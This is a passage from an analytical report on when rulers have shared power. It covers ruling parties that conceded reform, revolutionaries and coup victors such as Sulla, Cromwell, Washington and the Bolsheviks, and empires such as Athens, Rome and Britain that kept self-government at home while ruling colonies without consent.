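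Slater and Wong think three things are needed. The party must be strong enough to expect victory, usually because it has a capable state and has overseen decades of economic growth. It must also get a clear warning that its power has started to decline, such as a disappointing election, a financial crisis, protests against its right to rule, or a threat from a superpower to withdraw support. Finally, its leader must decide that reform is the best way to stay in power longer. They call this moment the "bittersweet spot". Before then, the party has no reason to take a risk, and if it waits too long, it will lose the election and perhaps face revenge.

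If this is right, strength alone does not lead a party to share power, and a party at its peak with no sign of decline would carry on as before. In 2012 Slater and Wong thought Singapore's People's Action Party was ideally placed to concede because it had just suffered mild losses, but they doubted that the warning was strong enough. The party did not make the kind of concession they had in mind, and in 2025 it won 87 of 97 elected seats. Slater and Wong also thought Malaysia's ruling party had missed its best opportunity in 1998, partly because the signs of trouble were ambiguous. These explanations are hard to test because nobody can measure in advance how clear a warning is, so it is easy to decide afterwards that a party that conceded had received a clear one.

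Michael Miller's *Shock to the System* (2021) reports a similar pattern over a much longer period. More than nine in ten democratic transitions since 1800 either followed a violent shock, such as a coup or civil war, or were led by an established ruling party that later regained power in democratic elections. The old regime has usually lost much of its power already after a violent shock, and a party that returns to office has given up less than it seemed to. Any cases in which secure rulers left for good are among the remaining transitions, which make up less than a tenth of the total.

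Miller's result depends partly on hindsight, though. A party that returned to office after ten years may have expected to stay out of power, and most large parties in a lasting democracy return eventually. The finding shows that reform often harmed ruling parties less than it seemed to, but not that they knew this at the time.

### Four possible exceptions

Treisman names Frederick VII of Denmark as a king who consciously chose reform. Frederick inherited an absolute monarchy in January 1848 and promised a constitution within days, following his father's plans. This was a month before the revolution in Paris, so he was not simply reacting to it. But in January he proposed only a modest assembly shared with the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, where German nationalism was growing. By March revolution was spreading across Europe, the duchies were close to revolt, and about 15,000 people marched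 to the palace in Copenhagen to demand new ministers. Frederick had dismissed the old ministers before the crowd arrived. The constitution he signed in June 1849 went much further than his first proposal.

Denmark's 1849 constitution gave the vote to most men over 30 with their own household, but not to women, servants or people on poor relief. The king still chose the ministers. Frederick's successor, Christian IX, kept conservative governments in office for decades against the majority in the lower house, and from 1885 to 1894 one of them governed with provisional budgets that the house had not approved. The king did not accept a government drawn from that majority until 1901. The *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (Treisman, 2020) lists three Danish episodes, in 1849, 1901 and 1915, when women won the vote. The constitution has survived, with revisions, for more than 175 years,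 but for the first 50 the elected house could not make the king appoint a government it supported.

İsmet İnönü of Turkey had fewer domestic reasons to give up power. In 1945 he was president and led the only legal party, and no one in the country could have overthrown him. That November he said publicly that Turkey lacked an opposition party, and two months later four politicians from his own party founded the Democrat Party. Officials rigged the 1946 election against it. İnönü then restrained his party's hardliners, and a new law required a secret ballot and had judges supervise the next election. In 1950 the Democrats won about 53 per cent of the vote and more than four fifths of the seats, and İnönü left office.

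The pressure on İnönü came mainly from abroad. In 1945 the Soviet Union demanded territory in eastern Turkey and bases on the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. İnönü needed American protection and had reason to think the United States would more readily protect a democracy. American military aid began in 1947. Historians disagree about how much foreign pressure mattered compared with his own convictions and postwar discontent at home. His party also expected to win in 1950, so he may not have thought he was giving up much.

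Still, the voters defeated an established ruling group and it left, so this case counts as evidence on the third question. Political rights were fairly broad, since women already had the vote, but the authorities had closed the socialist parties in 1946. The new system lasted only ten years. The Democrats used their huge majority to seize the opposition's property and prosecute journalists. The army overthrew them in 1960 and later hanged their prime minister, Adnan Menderes.

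In Taiwan, power-sharing has lasted much longer. The Kuomintang (KMT), which had ruled mainland China until the communists defeated it in 1949, governed the island under martial law for 38 years. When its opponents illegally founded a party in 1986, President Chiang Ching-kuo tolerated it, and he lifted martial law in 1987. The KMT won the first direct presidential election in 1996, lost the next one in 2000, and handed over the presidency.

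According to Slater and Wong, the KMT chose reform after its electoral dominance began to weaken in the early 1980s. A review of their later book in Inside Story also mentions demands from civil society and a growing Taiwanese nationalist movement. The party also depended on the United States, which had switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979 but remained Taiwan's main arms supplier. None of these pressures threatened the KMT with imminent overthrow, but its reliance on a democracy for defence gave it a good reason to democratise.

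Treisman is less willing to treat the outcome as the party's choice. His study lists Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui, among leaders who turned out to be more democratic than the colleagues who had accepted them. Party veterans later expelled Lee. The two accounts may describe different stages. Chiang may have begun a reform that he expected the KMT to survive, and Lee may have taken it further than the party wanted.

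Lee's reforms gave more people a share of political power. Until 1991, hundreds of seats in Taiwan's national assemblies belonged to members who had been elected on the mainland in the 1940s and never had to stand for re-election. In 1990 the constitutional court ruled that they must retire by the end of 1991, and they did. Power has changed hands several times since 2000, so the institutions have outlasted the leaders who created them and survived the defeat of the party, which had originally hoped to win.

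Of the four cases, Bhutan's is the closest to a free choice. In 1998 King Jigme Singye Wangchuck handed daily government to a cabinet elected by the National Assembly, and gave the assembly the power to remove him by a two-thirds vote. In 2005 he published a draft constitution and announced that he would abdicate. He stepped down in 2006, aged 51, and Bhutan held its first general election in 2008. There had been no mass movement for democracy inside the country, and many people told him they would rather he stayed. He replied that a country should not have to rely on the accident of birth for a good king.

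Bhutan's king was under some outside pressure. India funded a large part of his budget and had a treaty right to guide Bhutan's foreign policy until 2007. It still had influence in 2013, when it withdrew subsidies on cooking gas and kerosene shortly before Bhutan's election. As the king was giving up power, a Maoist rebellion and mass protests were also bringing down the monarchy in nearby Nepal. A far-sighted king might have decided to reform while he was still popular, much as the ruling parties Slater and Wong studied did, though his hope would have been to keep the throne for his family rather than to win elections.

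He also reformed after many potential opponents had gone. In the early 1990s, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people left or were forced out of the country, which had well under a million inhabitants. The government said they were illegal immigrants or had left willingly, but most of the refugees said officials and soldiers had driven them out. Those still in camps in Nepal could not vote in 2008.

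Elected politicians in Bhutan have accepted defeat. The governing party has lost all three general elections since the first, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against a tax increase that ministers had imposed without parliament's approval. It is much less clear whether any institution could defeat the king. Parliament can force him to abdicate by a three-quarters vote if a referendum confirms it, but it has never tried. The reformer's son has reigned since 2006, so Bhutan has not yet had a later successor who might regret the loss of royal power.

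## What have revolutionaries, coup-makers and civil war victors done once they had won?

Most winners of revolutions and civil wars have set up a dictatorship, though many had promised something better. They often have a freer choice than established rulers, because their main enemies are dead, in prison or abroad and the old constitution has usually gone. The results vary with how they won, perhaps because some kinds of victory leave more people able to stop the victor.

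### What usually follows a victory

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011) compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. It counts a campaign as a success if its full aim was met within a year of its peak and the campaign clearly helped to bring that about. The violent campaigns were mostly insurgencies and civil wars, and did not include military coups. Bartkowski (2017) gives the book's estimates of how likely a country was to be a democracy five years after a campaign ended.

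| Type of campaign | After success (%) | After failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 57 | 35 |
| Violent | 6 | 4 |

Armed victors almost never produced a democracy within five years. Of the countries where a peaceful campaign had failed, 35 per cent were democracies, about six times the share among countries where an armed campaign had won. The campaigners' use of power cannot explain that 35 per cent, because their campaigns had failed. Some of the gap probably arises because people are more likely to take up arms where the state is brutal or collapsing, and because some of the countries with peaceful campaigns were democracies already.

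These estimates are also in dispute. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables in April 2026, long after the figures above appeared. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, report that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument, and that modest changes to the statistical model undermine others. They think the data do not show a large advantage for nonviolence, but they do not think it backfires. In August 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan released a working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong* (listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*). The dispute is mainly about how much better peaceful campaigns do. The poor record of armed victors, which matters more here, is supported by other evidence.

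Even when democracy follows an armed campaign, it tends not to last. The War Prevention Initiative summarises a study of 112 democracies that replaced autocracies between 1955 and 2006, which found a median survival of 47 years when a nonviolent campaign was involved in the change and five years when a violent one was. One possible reason is that peaceful movements win when soldiers and officials stop obeying the government, and those people could later stop obeying the movement too. Armed victors have usually built their own army and defeated the forces that could oppose them.

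Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, studied the most thorough victories. From a list of 355 autocracies since 1900, plus a search for governments that fell within a year, they identified 20 that came to power through violent revolution from below, rebuilt the state and tried to transform society by force. All 20 began as dictatorships, but a list of autocracies would exclude any revolutionaries who founded a democracy. Levitsky and Way would expect the same result even without this exclusion, because seizing property or abolishing a class takes more coercion than a liberal democracy allows.

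They also found that 71 per cent of the revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 per cent of the others. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, it would be about 1.1 per cent for the revolutionary regimes and 5.4 per cent for the rest. Levitsky and Way explain the difference by the wars that revolutions provoke. A new regime that survives such a war emerges with united leaders, a loyal army and no rival organisations left in the country. The war therefore makes the regime more secure and removes the people who could have checked it. Voters eventually removed two of the 20 revolutionary regimes, in Nicaragua in 1990 and Mexico in 2000. Nicaragua's had been fighting rebels funded by the United States, and Mexico's had ruled for 85 years.

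Such a list would leave out José Figueres of Costa Rica, though his revolution may have been too mild to qualify anyway. In 1948 he won a six-week civil war that began after the legislature annulled Otilio Ulate's election as president. Figueres then ruled by decree for 18 months and abolished the army. His party won only four of the 45 seats in an assembly elected to write a constitution, and the assembly rejected his draft. He accepted both defeats and handed the presidency to Ulate in 1949, as he had agreed. He had outlawed the communists, and he could reasonably hope to win a later election, which he did in 1953. Still, few armed victors have let an elected body overrule them so soon, and Costa Rica has held competitive elections ever since.

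### Do coups lead to democracy?

Coup-makers already belong to the state, so they may have less to destroy. In *Are coups good for democracy?*, Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues studied 285 dictatorships between 1950 and 2015. The share of successful coups that led to democracy within two years rose from 14 per cent before 1990 to 40 per cent afterwards. But in both periods at least half of successful coups set up a new dictatorship, and repression tended to increase when they did. After allowing for other differences between regimes, the researchers found that coups made a new dictatorship more likely and had no statistically significant effect on the chance of democracy.

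Thyne and Powell (2016), in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, conclude that coups against dictators promote democracy. They argue that the new leaders need legitimacy and economic growth, and can get both by holding elections quickly. Even a failed coup may show a ruler that he has to reform to survive. Derpanopoulos and colleagues object that military regimes have more coups than other dictatorships and are also more likely to become democracies, so a coup can seem to cause a change that was coming anyway. Michael Miller, whose work on violent shocks the previous section described, then challenged their method. They disagreed about whether to compare the years around a coup with other years under the same regime or with the country's whole history. Comparing years within a regime rules out more false explanations, but leaves less variation for detecting an effect.

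Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015) sorted countries into broad bands from autocracy to full democracy and followed them for two years after each of 227 successful coups. The most common result, in 41 per cent of cases, was that the country stayed in the same band.

Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while competitive elections followed most of those after the Cold War. They attribute the change to Western governments, which began to make aid depend on elections. New rulers can also use elections to entrench themselves, as a reply published by Oxford University Press (2016) points out. The most likely explanation is still that foreign governments could now withhold aid that army officers wanted, since the officers presumably did not become more committed to democracy around 1990.

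Niger's army has sometimes kept power after a coup and sometimes given it up. Its coups in 1974 and 1996 produced dictatorships, and those in 1999 and 2010 led to elections within about a year. In 2023 soldiers overthrew an elected president, and in 2025 their leader took an oath to serve for five more years. By then Russia was offering military help without asking for elections.

### Four victors who faced an assembly

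The statistics cannot show what victors were thinking or which institutions they had to deal with, so the table covers four well-documented victors who had promised to respect a deliberative body or had inherited one. For each, it lists who was denied rights and how long the arrangement lasted, which are two of the report's four questions.

| Victor | Who had no real share in decisions | How long the arrangement lasted |
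|---|---|---|
| Sulla (Rome) | Women, slaves, and the sons and grandsons of men he had outlawed, whom he barred from office | About 11 years for its main limits on popular officials |
| Cromwell (England) | Women, most poorer men, Catholics, and men who had fought for the king | Less than six years |
| Washington (United States) | Women, nearly 700,000 slaves, Native Americans, and many men without property | The constitution is still in force, and presidents kept to two terms until 1940 |
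| The Bolsheviks (Russia) | Employers, private traders and clergy at first, then anyone outside the party | Until 1990, when the party gave up its legal monopoly |

Lucius Cornelius Sulla captured Rome in 82 BC, claiming to defend its traditional government. A law then made him dictator without a time limit, although earlier dictators had served at most six months. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and one ancient writer put the dead at 4,700. He then largely did what he had said he would. He doubled the Senate, a council of former officials, to about 600 members and gave senators control of the criminal juries. He also took away most of the powers of the tribunes, whom ordinary citizens elected and who could propose laws and veto decisions. Rome's government became more deliberative, at least for senators, and less pluralistic.

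Sulla gave up the dictatorship and had retired to the country by 79 BC, though nobody in Italy could have forced him out. His retirement was fairly safe, since he had settled tens of thousands of his veterans on confiscated land that they would lose if his enemies returned. But the Senate he left in charge had no troops of its own and depended on generals to protect it. Within about a year of his death in 78 BC, a former consul marched on Rome with an army. In 70 BC Pompey and Crassus, two of Sulla's former commanders, pleased the voters by restoring the powers he had taken from the tribunes. Augustus later let the Senate go on meeting but made sure he controlled the armies.

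Oliver Cromwell rose to power in the army that fought Charles I in Parliament's name. At Putney in 1647, its officers and representatives of the ordinary soldiers debated who should have the vote. A year later the army kept more than 200 members out of the House of Commons because they wanted to negotiate with the king, and those who remained had him tried and executed. Cromwell used musketeers to expel the remaining members in 1653. Army officers chose the members of the next parliament, which handed its power back to him within six months.

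A written constitution then made Cromwell Lord Protector and promised regular parliaments that would sit for at least five months. The first one demanded more control over the army, and he dissolved it after 20 weeks, counting each month as four weeks to meet the minimum. When a merchant challenged the legality of a customs duty in 1655, the government jailed his lawyers, and the chief justice resigned. Cromwell's council kept about 100 elected members out of the next parliament. Even so, the remaining members voted down a tax that paid for military government in the regions, and he accepted the defeat. They then offered him the crown, which he refused after senior officers objected. The army could stop him on almost anything, while Parliament could do so only occasionally. He dissolved the second parliament in 1658 and died seven months later.

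Cromwell's parliaments sometimes opposed pluralism. He wanted freedom of worship for most Protestants, but many members did not. In 1656 Parliament had the Quaker James Nayler whipped and branded for blasphemy, and Cromwell asked what authority it had to do so.

George Washington commanded the American army from 1775 under a commission from the Continental Congress, which represented the 13 states. He promised to return to private life after the war with Britain. In March 1783 Congress owed his officers years of pay, and an anonymous letter urged them to refuse to disband until they got it. Washington spoke against this at their camp in Newburgh, New York, and the plan collapsed. That December he resigned his commission to Congress and went home.

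Washington would have found it hard to seize power. Most of the soldiers had gone home, and Congress could not levy taxes, so capturing it would have brought him little money. The states had their own legislatures, courts and militias, and he would have had to defeat them one by one. Congress was so weak physically that in June 1783 it had fled Philadelphia to escape a few hundred mutinous soldiers. But it had appointed Washington and directed the war, and the states recognised it as their common authority.

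As president from 1789, Washington lost some contests he cared about. In 1795 the Senate rejected John Rutledge, his choice for chief justice, by 14 votes to 10. To put down a tax revolt in 1794, he needed a judge to certify that the courts could not cope and had to rely on state militias for troops. He declined to stand for a third term in 1796, although he would very probably have won.

The Bolsheviks, Vladimir Lenin's revolutionary Marxist party, spent much of 1917 accusing Russia's provisional government of delaying elections to a Constituent Assembly. After seizing power that autumn, they described their own government as provisional until the assembly met, and they let the elections go ahead. The Bolsheviks won about 24 per cent of the vote, and the Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mainly from peasants, won about 40 per cent. On the day the assembly opened in January 1918,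 troops fired on a crowd marching in its support. The delegates refused to endorse the Bolshevik programme. Early the next morning the commander of the guard told them to leave because his men were tired, and the assembly never met again.

Lenin argued that the soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers, were more democratic than any parliament. He also said the Socialist Revolutionaries had drawn up their candidate lists before their left wing broke away to support him. The second point was true, but Rosa Luxemburg, a fellow Marxist, replied in 1918 that the remedy was a new election. That spring the Bolsheviks lost elections to many city soviets and closed some of those too.

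The Bolsheviks did not yet hold decisive power in Russia as a whole. Only an armistice was holding back the German army, which resumed its advance in February, and a civil war was beginning. In Petrograd, though, the assembly had no force that could protect it. The Bolsheviks did not bring back other parties after winning the civil war, so the war alone probably does not explain the dictatorship. In 1921 they also banned organised factions within their own party. They still faced peasant revolts and a naval mutiny that year, so this only partly tests whether safety makes rulers more tolerant.

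### Was it character or circumstance?

The best argument that circumstances explain what victors did with power is that some had much more to lose by giving it up. Washington handed power to people who had wanted independence as much as he did, and he could go home to a large estate without fearing for his life. Cromwell had signed a king's death warrant. A free election in his lifetime might well have brought back the monarchy, as one did in 1660. The new government then dug up his body, hanged it and executed several other signatories. The Bolsheviks would have had to hand power to a party they had just overthrown. Washington never had to choose between an elected assembly and the cause he had fought for. If he had commanded a well-paid army in a country with one capital, and had expected Congress to invite the British back, he might have behaved more like Cromwell.

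The evidence on coups supports the same conclusion. Coup-makers became much more likely to allow democracy once foreign donors asked for it. Washington is also a poor guide to what victors normally do, since giving up power made him famous largely because so few others have done it.

But circumstances do not explain everything Washington did. At Newburgh, some of his officers, in the same position and with the same grievance, were willing to threaten Congress. In December 1776 Congress had given him sweeping powers for six months, and he used them sparingly. Nobody forced him out in 1796, though he was 64, tired and under attack in the newspapers.

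Rome offers a better comparison, because two men won civil wars there within 40 years and both became dictator. Sulla resigned, but Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life in 44 BC, and reportedly said that Sulla did not know his ABC when he gave up the dictatorship. The republic was weaker by Caesar's time and he had different enemies, which may partly explain why the two men acted differently. Still, it is hard to explain Sulla's resignation without mentioning what he believed or wanted.

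Character therefore seems to have affected whether a victor stepped down much more than what happened afterwards. Sulla gave up power willingly, but the institution he left could not defend itself from the next general. The institutions Washington left faced a harder test in 1801, after his former allies, the Federalists, had lost the presidency to Thomas Jefferson. Jefferson and his running mate had tied in the electoral vote, so the House of Representatives had to choose between them. Federalists there held out for 35 ballots before letting Jefferson win on the 36th. Some had considered denying him the office altogether, and the governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia, who supported Jefferson, had prepared to call out their militias if the Federalists tried.

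## Have empires kept self-government at home while denying it abroad?

The American republic that survived the crisis of 1801 gave its voters real power over their rulers while nearly 900,000 people there lived in slavery. Empires make a similar division, usually by territory. Citizens of the ruling state can vote and take officials to court, while people in a conquered province must obey whatever those officials decree. The conquerors hold decisive power in the province as long as they can put down revolts and keep rival empires out.

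Some writers have claimed that a free people can rule others without their consent and stay free. Others have claimed that empire eventually destroys freedom at home, because the armies, fortunes and habits acquired abroad come back. The usual test cases are Athens, Rome and Britain, but three famous empires can show only how either result comes about, not how common it is.

### Athens

In 478 BC Athens began to lead what historians call the Delian League, an alliance of Greek cities against Persia. Members contributed ships or money, and most came to prefer money, which Athens spent on its own fleet. When the island of Naxos tried to leave, Athens used that fleet to force it to stay. By 431 BC the allies were paying about 600 talents a year, when one talent paid a warship's crew for a month.

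Athens became more democratic as its empire grew. Every adult male citizen could attend the assembly, which decided on war, peace and the treatment of subject cities. The city began to pay jurors, so poor men could afford to serve. Poor citizens also rowed the fleet, which gave them political influence. But in 451 BC the assembly limited citizenship to people with two Athenian parents. Women, slaves, resident foreigners and the people of the subject cities could not vote in the assembly.

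Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos, revolted against Athens in 428 BC and surrendered the next year. According to Thucydides, in *The Mitylenian Debate*, the angry Athenian assembly voted to kill all the city's men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. By the next day many citizens regretted the cruelty, and the authorities agreed to a second debate. Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, told the Athenians that their empire was a despotism held together only by fear. Diodotus replied that they should consider Athens's interest, not justice. He argued that the threat of death would not deter rebels, because they always expect to win. If surrender also meant death, they would hold out to the end and leave Athens a ruined city that could pay nothing. He also warned that killing Mytilene's common people, who had forced the surrender once they got weapons, would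 turn the poor in every other city against Athens.

Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands. The crew of a second ship ate while they rowed and arrived just after the Athenian commander had read the first order.

This was real deliberation, since argument reversed a decision within a day and saved thousands of lives. The people whose lives were at stake, however, had no vote. Their envoys could only lobby for the second debate and supply the rowers with food and wine. Compassion seems to have reopened the question, yet the speaker for mercy thought it wiser to argue from revenue. But Thucydides wrote the speeches, so the cold reasoning may be partly his.

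The assembly still voted, on Cleon's motion, to execute more than a thousand men whom it held responsible for the revolt. The Athenians divided most of the island's farmland into 3,000 lots, reserved 300 for the gods and gave the rest to Athenian citizens. The Lesbians kept farming the land for a yearly rent of two minae a lot, or 90 talents in total, about 15 per cent of what all the allies had paid in 431. Some of the voters who decided Mytilene's fate could therefore expect to profit from it. Eleven years later the Athenians besieged the small neutral island of Melos, killed the men they captured and enslaved everyone else.

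The history of Athens only partly supports the claim that empire destroys freedom at home. In 415 BC the assembly sent a huge force to conquer Sicily and lost nearly the entire force. Oligarchs used the crisis to seize power in 411, promising that Persia would pay for the war if Athens gave up democracy. The fleet refused to obey them, and full democracy returned in 410. Sparta then won the war, ended the empire and installed another oligarchy, which the Athenians overthrew in 403. Their democracy lasted another 80 years, with much less power abroad, until Macedon defeated them and restricted the vote to richer men.

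### Rome

Rome took its first overseas province, Sicily, in 241 BC and went on electing its magistrates every year for almost two centuries. The empire weakened self-government slowly, through the army. Farmers who served for a summer and went home could not garrison Spain, so soldiers began to spend years abroad. In 107 BC the consul Marius openly recruited men without property. They needed land when they left the army, and the Senate was reluctant to provide it. A victorious general might, and he also had plunder to share. When rivals tried to take away Sulla's command in 88 BC, his soldiers followed him to Rome, though all but one of his senior officers refused. Julius Caesar spent most of the 50s BC conquering Gaul and marched on Italy when the Senate told him to give up his army.

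Historians now think Marius changed less than this story suggests, because Rome had long been lowering the property requirement. Feuds among the nobility also gave generals a reason to use their troops at home. But only the wars of conquest gave one man command of so many experienced soldiers for so long.

Caesar's heir Octavian defeated his last rival in 31 BC. Four years later he announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people, and the Senate gave him the name Augustus and control of the provinces that held most of the legions. From 23 BC he also had the powers of a tribune, including the veto, and could overrule other governors. He ran Egypt, which supplied much of Rome's grain, through his own appointee and barred senators from going there without permission. In AD 6 he set up a treasury to pay retiring soldiers, which made them depend more on the emperor and less on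 individual generals, whose hold over their troops had ruined the republic.

Under Augustus the Senate debated, consuls took office every year and voters still met to elect them. In his own account of his reign, he claimed to have no more legal power than his colleagues. Yet no court, election or vote could defeat him on anything important. His successor moved the elections to the Senate in AD 14, and the people of Rome hardly protested.

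The Romans granted citizenship to outsiders much more readily than the Athenians did. Their Italian allies went to war for it in 91 BC, and Rome granted it to most of them within about two years. But citizens had to come to the city to vote, so few Italians could vote regularly. Emperors later spread citizenship through the provinces, and in AD 212 Caracalla gave it to almost every free person in the empire. Citizenship still brought legal protection then, but it had given people no share in government for two centuries. The provinces had lost little when the republic fell, since they had never had a vote in it. The historian Tacitus wrote that they accepted the new regime because they had suffered from the nobles' feuds and greedy governors.

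### Britain's two kinds of colony

Britain combined growing freedom at home with despotism abroad for much longer than Athens did. By 1885 about 60 per cent of British men could vote, and by 1928 all adults could. India's central legislature had no elected members until 1910, and even then British officials could override them. In 1919 the officials passed a law allowing detention without trial over the opposition of the elected Indian members. A few weeks later troops fired on an unarmed crowd at Amritsar and killed at least 379 people. By 1937 about 30 million Indians could vote for provincial governments with real powers, but two years later the viceroy took India into the Second World War without consulting them.

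The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote the best-known defence of letting some colonies govern themselves and not others. In *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, a chapter published in 1861, he divided large colonies by whether he thought their people were ready for representative government. He thought Canada and Australia were ready and should run their own internal affairs, though he admitted that Britain had accepted this only after a rebellion in Canada. He thought India was not ready, and that the right government for an unready people was whichever one would help them advance fastest, which might be a despotism. Mill argued that a good native despot was a rare accident and soon died, whereas a more advanced country ought to be able to supply good despots without interruption. He called rulers who did not even aim at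 this "selfish usurpers".

Mill was much less confident about how to do it. He thought the obvious method, having a minister govern India and answer to the British Parliament, was about the worst available. He argued that ministers govern well when they answer to the people who live under their laws, but British voters knew almost nothing about India and would not suffer from mistakes there. Foreign officials would also depend on local informants and tend to trust the most servile ones. Mill concluded that the most a ruling nation could do was appoint some of its best people to look after the country it ruled.

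His theory lets the rulers judge when their subjects are ready for self-government, and rulers who enjoy their position have a reason to keep saying they aren't. He gave no test that Indians could pass and no date by which Britain should leave. Elsewhere in the same book, he argued that people learn to govern themselves by taking part in government, which a despotism prevents. And if neither Indians nor British voters could usefully correct the officials, good government depended on choosing good officials generation after generation.

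Mill also rejected a parliament for the whole empire. He asked how an Englishman would like to depend on an assembly in which Canadians, South Africans and Australians held two thirds of the seats. He did not consider seats for India. In 1931 India had about 353 million people and the United Kingdom 46 million, so Indians would have held nearly 90 per cent of the seats in a joint parliament with seats allotted by population. The British could extend the vote to their own poor and remain self-governing, but giving Indians an equal vote in a joint parliament would have ended British control of both countries.

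### Does the abuse come home?

Edmund Burke, a politician and political thinker, worried about this 80 years before Mill wrote. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, he supported a bill to put the East India Company's government under commissioners named by Parliament. He argued that all power over other people is a trust. Those who hold it must use it for the benefit of the people they rule, answer for how they use it, and lose it if they seriously abuse it. Parliament had given the Company its power over some thirty million Indians, so Parliament was responsible for how the Company used it. Burke also believed that anything that protected India from oppression would protect the British constitution from "its worst corruption", and that the two countries should separate if Britain could not govern India well without governing itself badly.

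He was particularly worried that men who had made fortunes in India were buying seats in the House of Commons, where they could protect the people who had helped to enrich them. His opponents feared corruption too, but thought the bill would cause it by giving politicians thousands of jobs in India to hand out. The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords rejected it after George III let them know that he would treat its supporters as enemies. Burke later led the prosecution of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, before the House of Lords. The trial began in 1788, and the Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

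Burke wanted British rule in India to be accountable to Parliament, but he did not propose that Indians govern themselves. He told the Commons that God had placed the British in India and they must do the best they could there. Mill later dismissed Burke's remedy because Parliament neither knew nor cared enough about India. The Hastings trial supports both of them to some extent. It showed that a free legislature could try a colonial ruler, but no Indian had a say in the verdict, and British interest in the trial faded long before it ended.

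The general fear proved wrong for Britain, at least in its strong form, because the vote widened for most of the time the empire was growing.

In some other countries, colonial armies did endanger freedom at home. In 1936 General Franco used Spain's army in Morocco to attack the republic at home, and he ruled as dictator until 1975. In May 1958 French officers and settlers in Algeria rebelled because they feared that the French government would negotiate with Algerian nationalists. Paratroopers seized Corsica and prepared to land near Paris, and parliament handed power to Charles de Gaulle, who replaced the constitution. France remained a democracy, but its army had brought down a government. In Portugal the effect was the opposite. Officers tired of fighting in Africa overthrew a dictatorship in 1974, and free elections followed a year later.

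Britain may have avoided a revolt by its commanders abroad because Parliament controlled the army's money and most of the soldiers in India were Indians, thousands of miles from London. Even so, nearly 60 cavalry officers in Ireland said in 1914 that they would rather leave the army than act against opponents of Irish self-government, and ministers promised them in writing that they would not have to. The danger therefore seems to depend less on whether a country has an empire than on whether its commanders abroad have troops who will follow them and a reason to turn on their government.

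### Settlers and the vote

Settlers who took representative government abroad usually kept it for themselves. *Colonial Institutions and Democracy* (Paine 2018) records which of 119 colonies had an elected legislature in each year from 1600 to 1945. It counts a place as a settler colony if Europeans ever made up at least 5 per cent of its population. The table gives the paper's estimates of how likely each kind of colony was to have an elected legislature in a given year.

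| Type of colony | British (%) | Other empires (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Settler | 71 | 11 |
| Non-settler | 13 | 9 |

Spanish and Portuguese settlers came from absolute monarchies and seldom got elected assemblies, which suggests that people take the institutions they know with them. But in most settler colonies Europeans were a minority who owned much of the best land, and giving more people the vote would have threatened them.

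In the British Caribbean, planters voluntarily gave up their own elected assemblies to keep power from the majority. After Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s, they raised the property requirements for voting. In 1863 Jamaica had 1,457 voters in a population of about 441,000. After former slaves rebelled at Morant Bay in 1865, the governor warned the assembly that only a strong government could prevent more violence, and it voted to abolish itself and accept direct rule from London. By 1880 only four British colonies in the region still had elected legislatures. Paine shows that the planters feared losing their assemblies to black representatives, though they also hoped that strong government would attract investment to a declining sugar industry.

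White settlers in Africa instead held on to power. Paine estimates that across 43 African countries between 1955 and 1970, about 70 per cent of people in non-settler territories had the legal right to vote, compared with 26 per cent in settler ones. Whites in Southern Rhodesia were about 6 per cent of the population and had half the land. All six African territories he classes as settler colonies went through a war before the majority gained power. In South Africa, some black and mixed-race men in the Cape could vote when the country was formed in 1910, but by 1956 the national parliament had taken away what remained of that right.

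### What did colonial rule leave behind?

Defenders of the British Empire often point out that India and Jamaica have been democracies for most of the time since independence. Lee and Paine (2019), in *British colonialism and democracy*, found that former British colonies started out considerably more democratic than other countries, but that most of the difference had disappeared by the end of the Cold War. They think the early difference arose because Britain more consistently required competitive elections before independence. Many of the new democracies then collapsed while the superpowers competed for allies, and international pressure later brought down dictatorships that other empires had left.

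An earlier paper, Lee and Paine's *What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?* (2017), compared each territory with itself before and after independence, allowing for worldwide trends. On an index of democracy from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.151 five years before independence, 0.295 at independence and 0.276 ten years afterwards. Nearly all the improvement therefore came while the colonial power was preparing to leave. Income, tax revenue and civil war showed no consistent change. The colonial powers had often said they were training people for self-government, but most of the training came in the last few years before independence.

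Elections probably came too late in many colonies to produce lasting democracy. Lee and Paine's *Colonial Origins of Democracy and Dictatorship* (2024) covers 107 countries that became independent from Western powers, all but eight of which had held at least one national election under colonial rule. Places with several decades of even minimally competitive elections usually became lasting democracies. Where elections started shortly before independence, a coup or a ruling party that rigged the system usually followed.

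*Democratic colonies and modern democracy* counts 30 democracies today among the 39 countries that were democratic before independence, but only seven among the 36 that were not. *Late colonial antecedents of modern democracy* also finds that representative bodies in the last years of colonial rule predict later democracy, while the size of the European population does not.

These results count against Mill's idea that despotism prepares people for self-government, but they do not prove that elections alone made democracy last. India and Jamaica had an educated middle class that demanded elections early, and the same people may have kept democracy going later. The comparisons also cannot show how democratic these countries would have been if nobody had colonised them.

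### What moved the line, and what ended colonial rule?

Athenians separated insiders from outsiders by parentage, and Romans did so by legal status. The British did so largely by race, although Mill said the test was readiness for self-government. Outsiders gained most when they could make it difficult to keep excluding them, as the Italians did by rebelling in 91 BC and the Canadians in 1837. Caracalla could extend Roman citizenship to nearly all free people in the empire because citizens no longer governed. Jamaica's planters gave up their own institutions, and South Africa's whites damaged theirs, when they thought a majority might use them.

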